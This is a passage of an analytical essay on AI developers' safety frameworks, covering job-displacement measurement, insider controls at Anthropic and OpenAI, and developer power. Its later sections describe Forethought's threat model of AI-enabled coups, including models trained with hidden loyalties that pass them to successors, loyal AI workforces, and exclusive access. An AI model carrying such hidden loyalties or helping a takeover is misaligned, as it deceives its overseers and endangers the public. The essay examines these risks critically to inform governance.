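Such lists may also be slow to change. Stelling and colleagues found that no company scored above 10% for its plans to look for entirely new kinds of risk before release. OpenAI's first framework emphasised a search for "unknown unknowns", which the 2025 version dropped. But Meta scored 63% on looking for new risks after release, and said it was willing to add "entirely novel risk domains".

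Ratings could make this inertia worse. Stelling and colleagues expect companies to respond to public assessments, partly because reputation affects recruitment and relations with regulators. A company that wanted a higher score from SaferAI would do better to write clearer thresholds for cyberattacks than to hire economists. Clearer thresholds would be useful, but they would give companies no reason to add job losses to their list of risks.

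### Whether a narrow promise is a firm one

Defenders of a narrow scope can reply that a narrow promise is more useful than a broad one because outsiders can check it. When xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document in which a developer normally reports test results, critics could point to xAI's written commitment to share evaluation results. A promise to "benefit society" would have given them much weaker grounds for complaint.

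Coggins and colleagues question how firm OpenAI's promises are. They examined its safety framework with a method from the study of everyday objects, which classifies whether an object demands, requests, encourages, discourages, refuses or allows an action. A locked door refuses entry, while a "please keep out" sign only requests that people stay away. On their reading, the framework requests that OpenAI evaluate a few risks but doesn't demand it, partly because the chief executive can make decisions without the internal advisory group.

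That is a demanding standard. Coggins and colleagues stress that the framework is "materially nothing more than a PDF file", but so are most company policies, and people often follow them even without a law like California's. Their study covers only the April 2025 document, not what OpenAI did in practice. It also concludes from the removal of the Medium capability level that OpenAI "encourages" the release of models with Medium capabilities. This seems too strong, since OpenAI said the level had played no operational role.

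Their main point holds despite these objections, because SaferAI found similar weaknesses across the industry. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" when describing important actions, including pausing development. Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would accept. Stelling and colleagues concluded that the frameworks currently work better as tools for companies to develop their own methods than as promises outsiders can hold them to. The industry has kept its commitments narrow but hasn't yet made them precise enough to get the full benefit.

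Adding more subjects wouldn't solve that problem, because a vague paragraph about employment would be no easier to check than a vague one about cyberattacks. Cohere and NVIDIA, the two companies whose policies cover discrimination, scored 8% and 16% overall, both below the median. Two companies are weak evidence, especially since the scoring gave no particular credit for covering discrimination. But they lost marks for much the same faults as the other companies, such as missing thresholds and weak oversight.

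Developers also reply that their frameworks were never meant to cover all of safety. This is true, and OpenAI does test for much more than its Tracked Categories. Coggins and colleagues list thirteen other subjects that OpenAI evaluated in its o3 and o4-mini models, including bias, hallucinations, deception and whether the models would identify people. This wider testing covered many present harms, but none of the thirteen subjects concerned employment, market concentration or political power.

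If the damage comes from the word "safety", developers could easily limit it by naming each policy after the risks it covers and listing the main exclusions on its first page. Anthropic and OpenAI already avoid the word in the titles of their main policies, although nearly everyone still calls them safety frameworks. Clearer labels would help evaluators and lawmakers avoid mistaking a catastrophe policy for a complete account of AI's dangers, but they wouldn't satisfy AI Now, because the same companies would still be writing the list.

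## Whether job losses can be measured and traced to a model

A framework's threshold for job losses would be of little use unless someone could measure those losses. A developer would have to find out what work its model can do, how employers respond, and whether they would have responded the same way to a competitor's model. Researchers now have good tests of what models can do and some informative data on employment, but they have barely begun to separate one developer's effect from another's.

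### What work a model can do

OpenAI's GDPval tests models on 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes how it works. The tasks come from nine large sectors of the US economy, and each requires something an employee might hand to a manager, such as a spreadsheet or a presentation. An expert in the field compares the model's version with a human professional's, without knowing which is which, and picks the better one or calls a tie. OpenAI chose the highest-earning jobs that people do mainly on computers, so the test covers little low-paid work.

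The independent tester Artificial Analysis runs its own version and rates models on the Elo scale, which is also used to rate chess players. Its *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard* puts Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 first with 1866 points, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder Full with 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with 1856. By the standard Elo formula, a model with a ten-point lead wins about 51% of direct comparisons. The ratings rank models against one another, so they don't show how close any model comes to matching a human accountant.

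Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index* is a harder test, because the AI has to complete a whole project that a client once paid for. Its 240 projects came from 358 freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace, and include floor plans, animated advertisements and data analysis. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. The AI gets the client's brief and files, and three evaluators compare its work with what the freelancer delivered. The AI passes if most of them think a reasonable client would accept its work.

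*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, 2025) introduced a test on which the best AI at the time succeeded in only 2.5% of projects. Less than a year later, Anthropic's Fable 5 succeeded in 15.8% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 6.3%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Anthropic has released newer models since, so the best rate today is probably higher.

Some of the increase probably came from giving the models more help. The testers supplied over thirty professional programs, allowed up to 24 hours per project, and added a second AI to criticise drafts. They also set Fable 5's spending limit at $150 per project, three times the usual limit. If every attempt cost the full $150 and 15.8% succeeded, a client would pay roughly $950 for each acceptable result, while the average project originally cost $633. Many attempts presumably cost less, and a sensible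 client would use AI only for work it does well. But an employer deciding whether to replace someone also has to count the cost of failed attempts and of the time people spend finding them.

Some failures are hard to spot. For example, GPT-5.5 handed in an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, but its actual 3D model was crude. The Center for AI Safety tried using an AI judge, which passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, nearly three times as many as the human evaluators did. Reliable tests of paid work therefore need human experts, which makes them slow and expensive.

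Even a high score would not be a forecast of job losses. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) points out that the tasks in both tests are well defined and fairly self-contained, so a model could do very well on them and still be unable to do a whole job. For example, the Remote Labor Index leaves out projects that involve dealing with clients. An accountant's job includes turning a folder of invoices into clean accounts, but also noticing that three invoices are missing and getting the sales director to find them.

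A forecaster would also have to predict adoption and demand. In the model behind Anthropic's *Scenarios for our Economic Future*, US unemployment in 2030 stays within its historical range even if AI raises growth to about twice the normal rate. Knowledge workers' wages and job prospects worsen in the scenarios where growth is faster than any in economic history.

A developer also may not be able to rule out job losses by showing that its model performs worse than professionals. In 2025, when no AI passed more than a few per cent of the Remote Labor Index, the number of writing projects on Upwork fell by 32% and translation projects by 20%, according to figures in *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网. Clients may have accepted worse work because it was nearly free, or used AI for a draft and finished it themselves. The comparison is rough, because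 the index covers only some of Upwork's categories and AI may not be the only cause of the fall.

### What work AI has displaced

The best-known evidence of displacement comes from payroll records. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), first published in August 2025 and since updated, counts between 3.5 and 5 million US employees each month at firms that used the payroll company ADP. It sorts occupations into five groups by how susceptible their tasks are to automation by language models.

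Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment among workers aged 22–25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and rose by about 10% in the other three. If both sets of occupations had started with 100 young workers, the more exposed set would have ended with about 89, which is 19% fewer than the other set's 110.

By the same measure, the gap was 15% in July 2025. More experienced workers had no comparable gap, and employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing existing ones. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people tend to use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help with them. An ordinary economic slowdown would not obviously produce that pattern.

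Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have measured AI's effect, and they give good reasons for caution. Some of the divergence began before ChatGPT. The gap also shrinks when they adjust for differences in education between occupations, though this is hard to interpret because, if AI is best at knowledge people learn from textbooks, adjusting for education would hide part of its effect.

The ADP sample also shows a wider gap than national surveys do. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), the researchers' summary of the update, reports that this discrepancy is concentrated in education, health care and public administration. The main sample contains only firms that stayed in the data throughout, so it misses jobs at new companies, although the researchers got similar results when they included firms that entered or left the data.

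Across all ages, employment grew by about 6% in the whole sample and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations, so the exposed occupations had slower job growth rather than mass unemployment.

Two Anthropic economists reached a similar conclusion with different data. *Labor market impacts of AI* (Massenkoff and McCrory, 2026) measured exposure partly by how much people actually use Claude for each occupation's tasks. It found no systematic rise in unemployment in the most exposed occupations, but it did find a 14% relative fall in the hiring of young workers, which was barely statistically significant. Axios' *Anthropic launches AI job destruction detector* (2026) reported that Anthropic intends the measure as an early-warning system for white-collar job losses.

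These two studies are compatible, because unemployment figures are a poor measure of reduced hiring. A graduate who can't find an accounting job may stay at university or work in a shop, and so won't be counted as unemployed. The shortfall may also be too small to detect in national figures. If 2 million young people had been expected to work in exposed occupations, a 19% shortfall would be 380,000 jobs, or about 0.2% of the US labour force. The national unemployment rate can move that much in a month for unrelated reasons. Figures for productivity or workers' share of national income are no easier to interpret, because they also depend on investment, interest rates and the mix of industries.

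US unemployment was 4.2% in June 2026, and McCrory, who heads Anthropic's economic research, wrote that he saw no significant effect of AI on the labour market (Fortune, 2026). *Anthropic：AI没有导致失业率的增加* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese account of his essay, reports that he expected this judgement to hold for only 12 months. He accepted that young people were finding it harder to get jobs exposed to AI, but pointed out that the labour market had cooled more since 2022 than in any other period on record outside a recession. When firms hire and dismiss few people, those looking for a first job suffer most.

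That explains why young people in general did badly, but it does less to explain why those in exposed occupations did so much worse than others their age. Employers might have hired too many people for those jobs during the pandemic, especially in technology, but the gap remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out technology firms and computer occupations.

Researchers also disagree about AI's effect on pay. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a study from the investment firm Apollo, compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025 using data on Claude usage. It found no detectable effect on employment, but estimated that real wage growth in highly exposed occupations had fallen by 6.7%, costing 5.8 million workers $28 billion a year, or about $4,800 each. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found nearly the opposite, that employment had adjusted but base pay had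 not.

The employment results may not conflict, because averages for whole occupations could easily hide a fall in the number of young workers. The wage result is harder to accept. Edlich and Slok found the largest effect, a 24.3% decline, among service workers, and no significant effect among top earners. Pay at the bottom of the US labour market grew unusually fast after the pandemic and then slowed, which could explain some of this result even if AI had no effect.

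Freelance markets may respond sooner than employers, because a client who no longer needs a translator can stop posting projects. Siddiq and Zhang of UCLA studied 49,610 Upwork freelancers and nearly 2.3 million contracts between January 2021 and March 2026. Demand in the most exposed categories fell by about 7% after ChatGPT arrived, according to SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026). Freelancers' education, experience and ratings also became worse predictors of who got hired, while their hourly rate became a better one, a loss of bargaining power that a count of jobs would not show.

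OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, published with Upwork in November 2026, reports that demand is shifting and that AI-related projects have larger budgets and involve more hours. This new work helps freelancers who can get it, though not necessarily those who lost the old projects. According to 虎嗅网, entry-level projects on Upwork fell by 29.3% in the first half of 2026, compared with 19.1% for the whole market.

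Developers have data that could help settle some of these arguments. Anthropic's Economic Index records which tasks people bring to Claude and whether they hand them over or work through them with the model. The payroll study and the Apollo study both use it. The June 2026 report on the index (Anthropic, 2026) added hourly usage patterns and a label for what each conversation produces. However, a usage log can show that someone reconciled invoices with Claude, but not whether a colleague used to do it. Anthropic began surveying users in April, partly to learn about effects outside their sessions with Claude, but people who never got hired may not be among those users.

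### Which model is responsible

To measure how AI in general has affected jobs, economists need firms or workers that it hasn't affected, and these are getting hard to find. They can compare firms that adopt AI with firms that don't, but a firm may adopt AI because it is growing quickly or is short of money, and either would change its hiring even without AI. Firms without AI may also lose customers to those that have it, or stop hiring because they expect to adopt it next year. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite these problems to explain why comparing firms has not settled the question.

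Anthropic's study of its own workforce comes closest to isolating one supplier's effect, since its staff rely heavily on Claude. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that junior staff made up a smaller share of technical hires while AI agents did more of the work. By August 2026, agents working interactively with employees logged six times as many hours as the employees did. Junior staff fell from 27% of technical hires to 9%, according to 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, a Chinese report on the study. In an internal survey in April, about a third of machine-learning managers said they had hired fewer people because of AI.

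The managers' answers are valuable because they link AI directly to hiring decisions, which payroll data can't do. But the share of junior hires can fall without any fall in the number of jobs, and Anthropic had tripled in size in a year. If a company went from hiring 100 technical staff to hiring 300, and the junior share fell from 27% to 9%, it would have hired 27 junior staff both times.

The study also compared 192 engineers who adopted agents with 74 who did not, and found that the adopters' code output rose sharply. *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary, notes the researchers' warning that the engineers did not adopt agents at random times. Outside researchers questioned the company's motives for publishing the study shortly before an expected stock market listing, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026). Few other employers resemble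 a fast-growing AI company that uses its own product.

The top three models in the GDPval-AA ranking come from three companies and are almost level, so if the ranking is a good guide, most employers could switch suppliers easily. On the Remote Labor Index, however, Fable 5 passed two and a half times as many projects as GPT-5.5 when the Center for AI Safety published the results. If only one company's model can do a piece of work acceptably, the loss of that work depends on that company, at least until a competitor catches up. Whether a developer's model makes a difference to job losses therefore varies with the kind of work and may change within months.

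Courts can sometimes divide responsibility for a harm among companies without knowing which one caused it. In 1980, California's Supreme Court considered claims over DES, a drug that had harmed the daughters of women who took it during pregnancy. The daughters could not identify who made the pills their mothers had taken, so the court let them seek damages from manufacturers in proportion to market share. A government could similarly divide the cost of supporting displaced workers among AI developers. But a decision about releasing a developer's next model depends on whether holding it back would save any jobs, and the developer's market share doesn't show that.

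A developer could get better evidence of whether a new model causes job losses by offering it to a random half of its business customers six months before the other half, then comparing how many people each group hired. Some customers in the second group would buy a competitor's model while they waited. This would make the result more useful, because customers would also do this if the developer withheld the model from everyone. The experiment would still miss effects on the customers' competitors, and six months might be too short for hiring to change much. The results would also arrive after half the customers already had the model, so they could inform only the next release.

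OpenAI set its biology thresholds without waiting for anyone to trace an attack to a model. Rejecting a jobs threshold because nobody can attribute past losses to one developer therefore holds jobs to a stricter standard than frameworks apply to weapons. A fairer test is whether holding back the model would reduce future losses, since frameworks also account for marginal risk when they deal with weapons.

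### Anthropic's test for replacing its own researchers

Anthropic's threshold for automated research already covers one group of workers, its own research staff. A model meets the threshold if it could replace them at up to about five times their cost. Anthropic would also consider the threshold met if AI progress doubled in speed and automation plausibly caused much of the increase.

Anthropic uses several kinds of evidence to decide this, rather than a single score. For Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it combined tests on research tasks with a staff survey and examples of where the model fell short of Anthropic's researchers. For the later Mythos 5, it noted that the model's abilities were on the expected trend and that outside testing by METR was consistent with its conclusion. In September, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 remained "well below the capability of our human researchers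 and engineers".

By then, the same company had already cut the share of junior staff among its technical hires by two-thirds, and some managers were hiring fewer people because of AI. A model can evidently change who gets a job long before it can replace a whole research department. Full replacement may be a sensible point to start worrying about runaway AI progress, but it would come much too late as a warning about employment.

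If the threshold is crossed, Anthropic plans to attempt ambitious security projects, monitor its AI development closely, and have at least one outside expert review its Risk Report. None of these measures concerns employment either. Still, the threshold shows that a developer is willing to use mixed evidence to judge whether AI can replace a group of staff, and to act on that judgment.

### The same threshold for accountants

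A developer could adapt this threshold to other occupations, though it would have to change nearly every part. For accountants, it might look like this:

| Part of the threshold | Anthropic's researchers | Accountants |
|---|---|---|
| Whose work | Research staff at one company | Staff at many employers, with different mixes of tasks |
| Ability | The model can replace all of them | A department can do the same work with half as many people |
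| Cost | Up to about five times the cost of the staff | Less than the staff's pay, including the cost of checking the model's work |
| Evidence | Task tests, staff survey, examples of failures, outside testing | Blind-graded tasks, then trials in accounting departments |
| Consequence | Stronger security, monitoring and outside review | Notice to governments, follow-up surveys of customers, possibly a staged release |

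The cost limit has to change because the two groups' employers would pay different premiums for AI. An AI company might pay five times a human researcher's salary for AI researchers that never sleep and that it can copy at will, but few firms would pay $400,000 for the work of an accountant who earns $80,000. A limit of five times human pay could still serve as an early warning. If the cost of doing the accountant's work with AI started at that limit and halved every year, it would match the accountant's pay in a little over two years.

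Testing could begin with something like GDPval, which has about 30 tasks for each occupation. If a model did well, the developer could pay for a trial in, say, 40 accounting departments, half of which would use the new model for three month-end closes. Researchers would record the hours worked and the errors people had to correct. Suppose a department spends $800,000 a year on ten accountants. If five people using the model could produce the same accounts, and the AI cost $100,000, the total would be $500,000 and the model would have crossed the threshold.

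A trial like this is feasible, and a developer could first test the method on its own finance staff. As with Anthropic's long biology trial, a newer model might be out before the results came in. A developer could not afford to run the trial for hundreds of occupations, so it would have to choose a few large ones where the quick tests suggested a problem.

The threshold breaks down when someone tries to turn the result into a number of lost jobs. Imagine a country with a million accountants, where the trial's results hold for every department:

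- If every employer adopts the model and the demand for accounting stays the same, 500,000 jobs disappear.
- If 40% of employers adopt it and their demand for accounting rises by a fifth because it is cheaper, 160,000 jobs disappear.
- If every employer adopts it and demand doubles, no jobs disappear.

All three outcomes are consistent with the same test result. Adoption matters much less for Anthropic's own threshold, because the company employs the researchers, controls the model and can decide how far to replace them. Whether accountants keep their jobs depends on thousands of other employers, whose plans the developer doesn't know.

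An estimate ranging from zero to half a million job losses would be a poor basis for blocking a release, but it would justify giving a labour ministry the test results and then asking a sample of business customers every few months whether they were hiring fewer accountants. Their answers would gradually narrow the range. Anthropic suggests that it may make sense to add earlier thresholds for automated research, with less demanding consequences than the main one. A duty to report on the hiring of accountants could work the same way.

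Reporting would also avoid much of the difficulty of tracing job losses to one model. If models from Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot all crossed the threshold within a few weeks, each company could send the ministry its results without working out whose model would put the accountants out of work.

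## Whether a framework can assess its own developer's power

A developer that wanted to know how its model affects accountants could ask a labour ministry to judge its test results. Assessing the developer's own power is more awkward, because its staff would be reporting on their employer.

An AI company could become too powerful in several ways. Its leaders could use its models to take over a government unlawfully. The company could grow lawfully until its customers had no alternative supplier. Or it could own a model that banks and power companies need to protect themselves, and so decide which of them to protect. A framework can do a good deal about unlawful power but hardly anything about market share. It could do more than Anthropic's does now about who gets access to models needed for protection.

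### How insiders could take over a government

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, explains how a very small group could use AI to seize a state. Even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers, and those people can refuse. Kulveit and colleagues start from the same observation when they describe people losing influence gradually, but Forethought is concerned with someone who takes power on purpose. It identifies three ways in which AI could help:

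- Loyal workforces: a leader replaces people with AI systems that obey only that leader, so nobody is left to refuse an unlawful order.
- Hidden loyalties: someone trains a model to serve one person secretly while it appears to work for everyone. If the model then helps to build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on to them.
- Exclusive access: a few executives or officials keep the most capable models for themselves, and gain a large advantage over everyone else in areas such as strategy and cyberattacks.

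All three depend on AI far more capable than the models of early 2025. The first two also require governments or armies to give AI important jobs. Forethought relies mainly on scenarios, so its report is better evidence that such a coup is possible than that one is likely. Its starting point is hard to dispute, since past plotters have needed a lot of cooperation. But executives of an AI company would also need data centres and electricity, which a government could cut off if it noticed in time.

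Forethought wants developers to prohibit help with coups in the documents that govern their models' behaviour and in their government contracts. It also recommends audits for hidden loyalties, security that holds even against senior executives, and more openness about what models can do and how developers use their computing power. It says developers should share their most powerful capabilities with several independent groups, so that no small group has sole access to them.

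Forethought accepts that a leader who wanted to seize power might remove these safeguards first, but points out that one person cannot remove all of them alone. Safeguards might also prevent the temptation, because a leader may only consider a coup once an opportunity appears. Powerful people also have a selfish reason to agree to safeguards early, while none of them knows who will end up in control.

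Much of this suits a framework fairly well. A developer can check who has permission to change a model, whether its logs are complete, and how far its internal models are ahead of its public ones.

Anthropic already has a small gap of that last kind. In August 2026 it disclosed an internal model, known only as Model 2, that was more capable than its Claude Mythos 5 and that its staff used heavily, according to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026). In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) reports that Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model can stand in for Anthropic's researchers, while Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. He also reports that Model 2 was only about a month's progress ahead on Anthropic's broader index of capabilities. A month's lead wouldn't help anyone overthrow a government, but the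 same comparison would show if the lead grew to a year.

The gap could grow for good reasons. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could catch up. The pause keeps new models away from criminals. If staff went on using newer models internally, the pause would also leave the company's insiders further ahead of everyone else.

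### What Anthropic promises about its own leaders

Anthropic's scaling policy addresses insiders under its threshold for automated research, which covers fields where fast progress could upset the global balance of power. The policy has separate columns for what Anthropic plans to do itself and what it recommends for the whole industry. They differ most where the company's own people are the danger:

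| Danger | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for all developers |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious staff | Keep logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for worrying behaviour | Make a strong argument that even insiders with the highest access would not become much more able to cause a catastrophe |
| The chief executive and most privileged engineers | No separate measure, though the logs should cover them | Controls or monitoring that stop them getting around an internal usage policy |
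| Models with dangerous goals | Assess models' behaviour systematically and check that training matches the company's published principles | Make a strong argument that nobody has trained such goals into a model, deliberately or by accident |

Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following" the recommendations in the last column "unilaterally". It therefore promises to watch its insiders but not to restrict its chief executive. Logs help people discover misconduct, whereas a control such as requiring two people to approve a change can prevent it. Logs also depend on someone acting on them. If an AI system flagged something the chief executive had done, the alert would have to reach somebody the chief executive could not overrule, and the policy does not name such a person.

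The policy's rules for whistleblowers have a similar gap. Staff can report a breach to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, or to at least one executive who does not answer to that officer. If the complaint is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. The policy has no such rule for complaints about the chief executive, although the board gets a quarterly update on all reports.

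Anthropic's existing security standard was not designed for this danger either. In May 2025, Anthropic excluded all sophisticated insiders from the threats the standard has to withstand. It had previously excluded only those working for a foreign state. Its reasoning made sense for biological weapons, where the main worry is many users getting around the safeguards, and a few employees who might steal a model add little to the risk. In a coup, however, the risk comes from those few employees.

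Anthropic's general reason for not promising more is that one careful company can't make the industry safe, but this hardly applies to limits on its own executives. A better defence is that strict internal controls slow down research. If every engineer needed permission to look at a colleague's work, a rival without such rules might overtake the company. That could justify leaving out the most burdensome controls, but not all of them. Requiring a second signature before anyone changes how a model treats the company's leaders would slow research very little.

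The gap between the columns became more important in November. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a 10 November filing that was part of Anthropic's preparations to sell shares to the public. In it, the company announced that it had met the threshold for automated research, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. The day before, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was unsure. Both statements can be true because the threshold covers the pace of progress as well as the ability of any one model.

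So the company has met, at least by forecast, its own test for when its insiders need restraining. The filing also warns that as Claude does more of the research, Anthropic "may lose visibility across certain processes". Anthropic was still working out what meeting the threshold would mean in practice. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records one of the plans tied to the threshold as complete in October. That plan, an automated system for finding ways around the company's biological weapons filters, is useful but has nothing to do with executives.

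OpenAI's framework requires the company's approach to the most dangerous capabilities to withstand malicious insiders as well as outsiders, rather than just advising the industry to do this. But it doesn't single out the company's leaders. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive chooses, makes the final decision on safeguards, though the board can reverse it. Google DeepMind's framework has no threat model in which the company's own leaders are the attackers. Anthropic's policy is the most explicit of the three about the danger, even though it makes the strongest safeguard only a recommendation.

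### Rules inside the model

If AI systems replace the soldiers and officials who could once refuse an order, one remedy is to train the AI to refuse. Anthropic takes this approach in its constitution, which describes how it wants Claude to behave. The January 2026 version forbids Claude to help any person or group seize extreme and illegitimate power over society, regardless of its instructions. It asks Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that a takeover has always needed, and to refuse even if the request comes from Anthropic. To judge whether power is legitimate, Claude should consider whether people are gaining it by fair and open means, and whether courts, elections or a free press can still check it.

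In late 2025, OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, ruled out using the company's models for persecution, mass surveillance or undermining people's participation in civic life. Those rules would cover much of what a new dictator might want, but they dealt less directly with a takeover by the company's own leaders.

Such rules suit a framework because a developer can test them much as it tests whether a model refuses dangerous requests about biology. Testers could write several hundred requests for help rigging an election, getting around a court or hiding an instruction in a new model, and count how often the model complied. They would also have to include legitimate requests, because a model that refused to help an opposition party plan its campaign would also be interfering in politics.

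The tests would miss a plotter who split the work into requests that each look harmless, such as asking which officials can authorise a payment, which an auditor might also ask. More seriously, the people who train the model can change its rules. The constitution covers the Claude models that Anthropic offers for general use, and the company has said that some specialised models do not fully fit it. The internal model that a plotter inside the company would use might therefore have the weakest rules.

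That is why Forethought recommends checking the training data and code as well as the finished model. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) considers the possibility that someone has deliberately given a model bad aims, which it calls engineered misalignment, and concludes that the risk is low. That section takes up less than one of the report's 186 pages, while each of the main ways a model might become misaligned by accident gets several pages. The conclusion may well be right for today's models. But hidden loyalties are the form of misalignment that a company's leaders could cause, so outsiders have the most reason to want the full argument here.

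### Power gained lawfully

A company can gain power with no hidden instruction if its customers can't manage without it. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated in late 2025 that Anthropic received 40% of businesses' spending on access to language models, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. Competition authorities often measure concentration by squaring each company's percentage share and adding the results. These three shares alone give 1,600 + 729 + 441, or 2,770. The 2023 US merger guidelines treat a market scoring above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

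Computing power is concentrated too. Amazon, Microsoft and Google had a little over 60% of the world market for cloud infrastructure in late 2025, and Amazon and Google both own part of Anthropic. These figures are about a year old, and cloud sales are only a rough guide to who controls the chips that run AI.

Three large sellers can still compete fiercely, and customers who can switch easily have some protection even when they have few suppliers. A test of one developer's model can't detect dominance, because it doesn't measure how good the alternatives are or how hard it is to switch to them.

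One figure in Anthropic's policy could still serve as an early warning. The policy's threshold for automated research can be met if AI progress doubles in speed. In Anthropic's example, an ordinary year's progress is equivalent to using nine times as much computing power, and a year at double speed is equivalent to using 81 times as much. If two companies began level and only one doubled its pace, its lead would be equivalent to nine times as much computing power after one year and 81 times as much after two. The slower company might copy some of the advances, and customers may not care about all of them. But the developer would be the first to know that such a gap was opening, and a competition authority would surely want to know too.

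As the first section explained, Anthropic's policy promises extra caution about catastrophic risks when the company has a lead. But Anthropic also counts its position as a benefit when it weighs benefits against dangers in its Risk Reports. The February and August reports each have a section on the benefits of operating at the frontier. Those listed in February include making safer practices practical for others and informing the world about AI.

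*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) makes the reasoning explicit. It describes a "Race to the Top", in which competitors copy a company's safety practices because these attract staff and customers. Amodei argues that this works better if the company is in the lead, while admitting that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. His argument could be correct, but it creates a problem in a risk assessment. The more influential Anthropic becomes, the larger this benefit appears, and the report has no corresponding entry for the harm that so much influence might do. A company that believed its competitors were reckless could use the same reasoning to justify almost any degree of dominance.

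Anthropic could correct this without measuring its market share. Whenever it counts its influence as a benefit, it could also describe what would happen if a worse chief executive took over, and what would stop that person from abusing that influence.

### Mythos and the choice of whom to protect

In April 2026, Anthropic decided that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was too dangerous to release to the public. The model could find serious software flaws and work out how to exploit them with little human help. The UK's AI Security Institute also found in testing that it could carry out multi-stage attacks.

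Anthropic limited the model to its own staff and a small number of customers, then to the members of a programme called Project Glasswing, who could use it only for defence. The members included Apple, Amazon Web Services, Google and JPMorgan Chase. Other developers would probably have similar models before long, and criminals would eventually get hold of one, so Anthropic wanted to give the companies that run important software time to find and repair its flaws first.

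Sharing the model with several large organisations makes good sense as a safety measure. Releasing it to everyone would have given attackers access on the same day as defenders. Keeping it inside Anthropic would have left the flaws unrepaired and given the company's staff sole use of a powerful tool for breaking into computers. Sharing it this way is also close to what Forethought recommends to protect against exclusive access.

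But Anthropic chose Glasswing's members, and how much this mattered depends on where the flaws were. If a member bank found a flaw in a free program that a thousand banks use, the repair would protect all of them, but a repair to its own payment system would protect only that bank, and its competitors would have to wait. A hospital group or a small country's electricity company could not pay to join, and might not have known it was at a disadvantage.

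Amazon and Google invest in Anthropic and supply it with computing power. This gives Anthropic a financial reason to favour them, but doesn't show that it did. They also run a large part of the internet's infrastructure, so any reasonable list would probably have included them. Outsiders therefore can't tell from the list whether Anthropic chose on merit.

Anthropic's scaling policy offered no guidance on the choice. It has no threshold for cyberattacks, and its commitments about restricted models cover how to keep the wrong people out, but not how to decide fairly who gets access. A framework could easily require the developer to publish its criteria in advance, disclose any financial ties to the organisations it picks, let others apply, and set a date by which it will widen access or explain why not.

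Publishing a full list of members would show criminals which organisations were still unprotected, and an appeals process would take time while the flaws remained unfixed. The developer could deal with both problems by giving the details to a small outside panel and publishing only the criteria. Alternatively, a government could choose the members. It has a better claim than the developer to decide which infrastructure matters most, but Forethought counts heads of state among the people most likely to misuse exclusive access, and developers and governments have already clashed over who controls a model's use.

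This kind of power leaves the clearest record of the three. Finding out who received a model, when, on what terms and who made the decision doesn't require a benchmark. A Risk Report could include this information for every model a developer considers too dangerous to sell openly.

### Who can overrule the company

Anthropic's experts draft each Risk Report and collect comments from colleagues and usually from trusted outsiders. After that, several groups have some say:

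| Who | What they can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Approve the report and decide what it means for development and release | They are assessing their own company |
| Board of directors | Approve changes to the policy; approve the report if the case for going ahead rests heavily on competitors' models being dangerous too | Otherwise hears about the report only after its approval |
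| Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest | Has the same say as the board on reports that rest on that comparison; can demand an outside review and must approve the reviewers | Has only a consulting role on changes to the policy |
| At least 200 employees | Read the full report and raise concerns | Cannot block it |
| Outside reviewers | Read the full report and publish their criticisms | Anthropic must call them in only if the trust asks or in narrow circumstances |

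The trust gained powers over outside review in April 2026, which partly answered Williams and Freund's earlier criticism that under the February version Anthropic would be "grading its own homework". But the trust did not use them to request a review of the August report, and thezvi thought it should request one next time. An earlier commentary by thezvi, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, concluded that "the central principle is trust" because the company can change the policy whenever it likes.

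Anthropic has to arrange an outside review of a Risk Report if the trust asks for one. Otherwise, a review is compulsory only if the report covers a model that crosses the threshold for automated research and Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that a reader couldn't judge its conclusions. According to the November announcement, Anthropic has met the threshold because of its expected pace, but it doesn't think any released model has crossed it, so the first condition may not yet apply. But its plan for when the threshold is met includes Risk Reports with at least one outside review. Anthropic could resolve this uncertainty by having the next report reviewed in full.

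In practice it has done more than the minimum. METR has reviewed parts of both the February and August reports, and the results are the best evidence of what outsiders can achieve.

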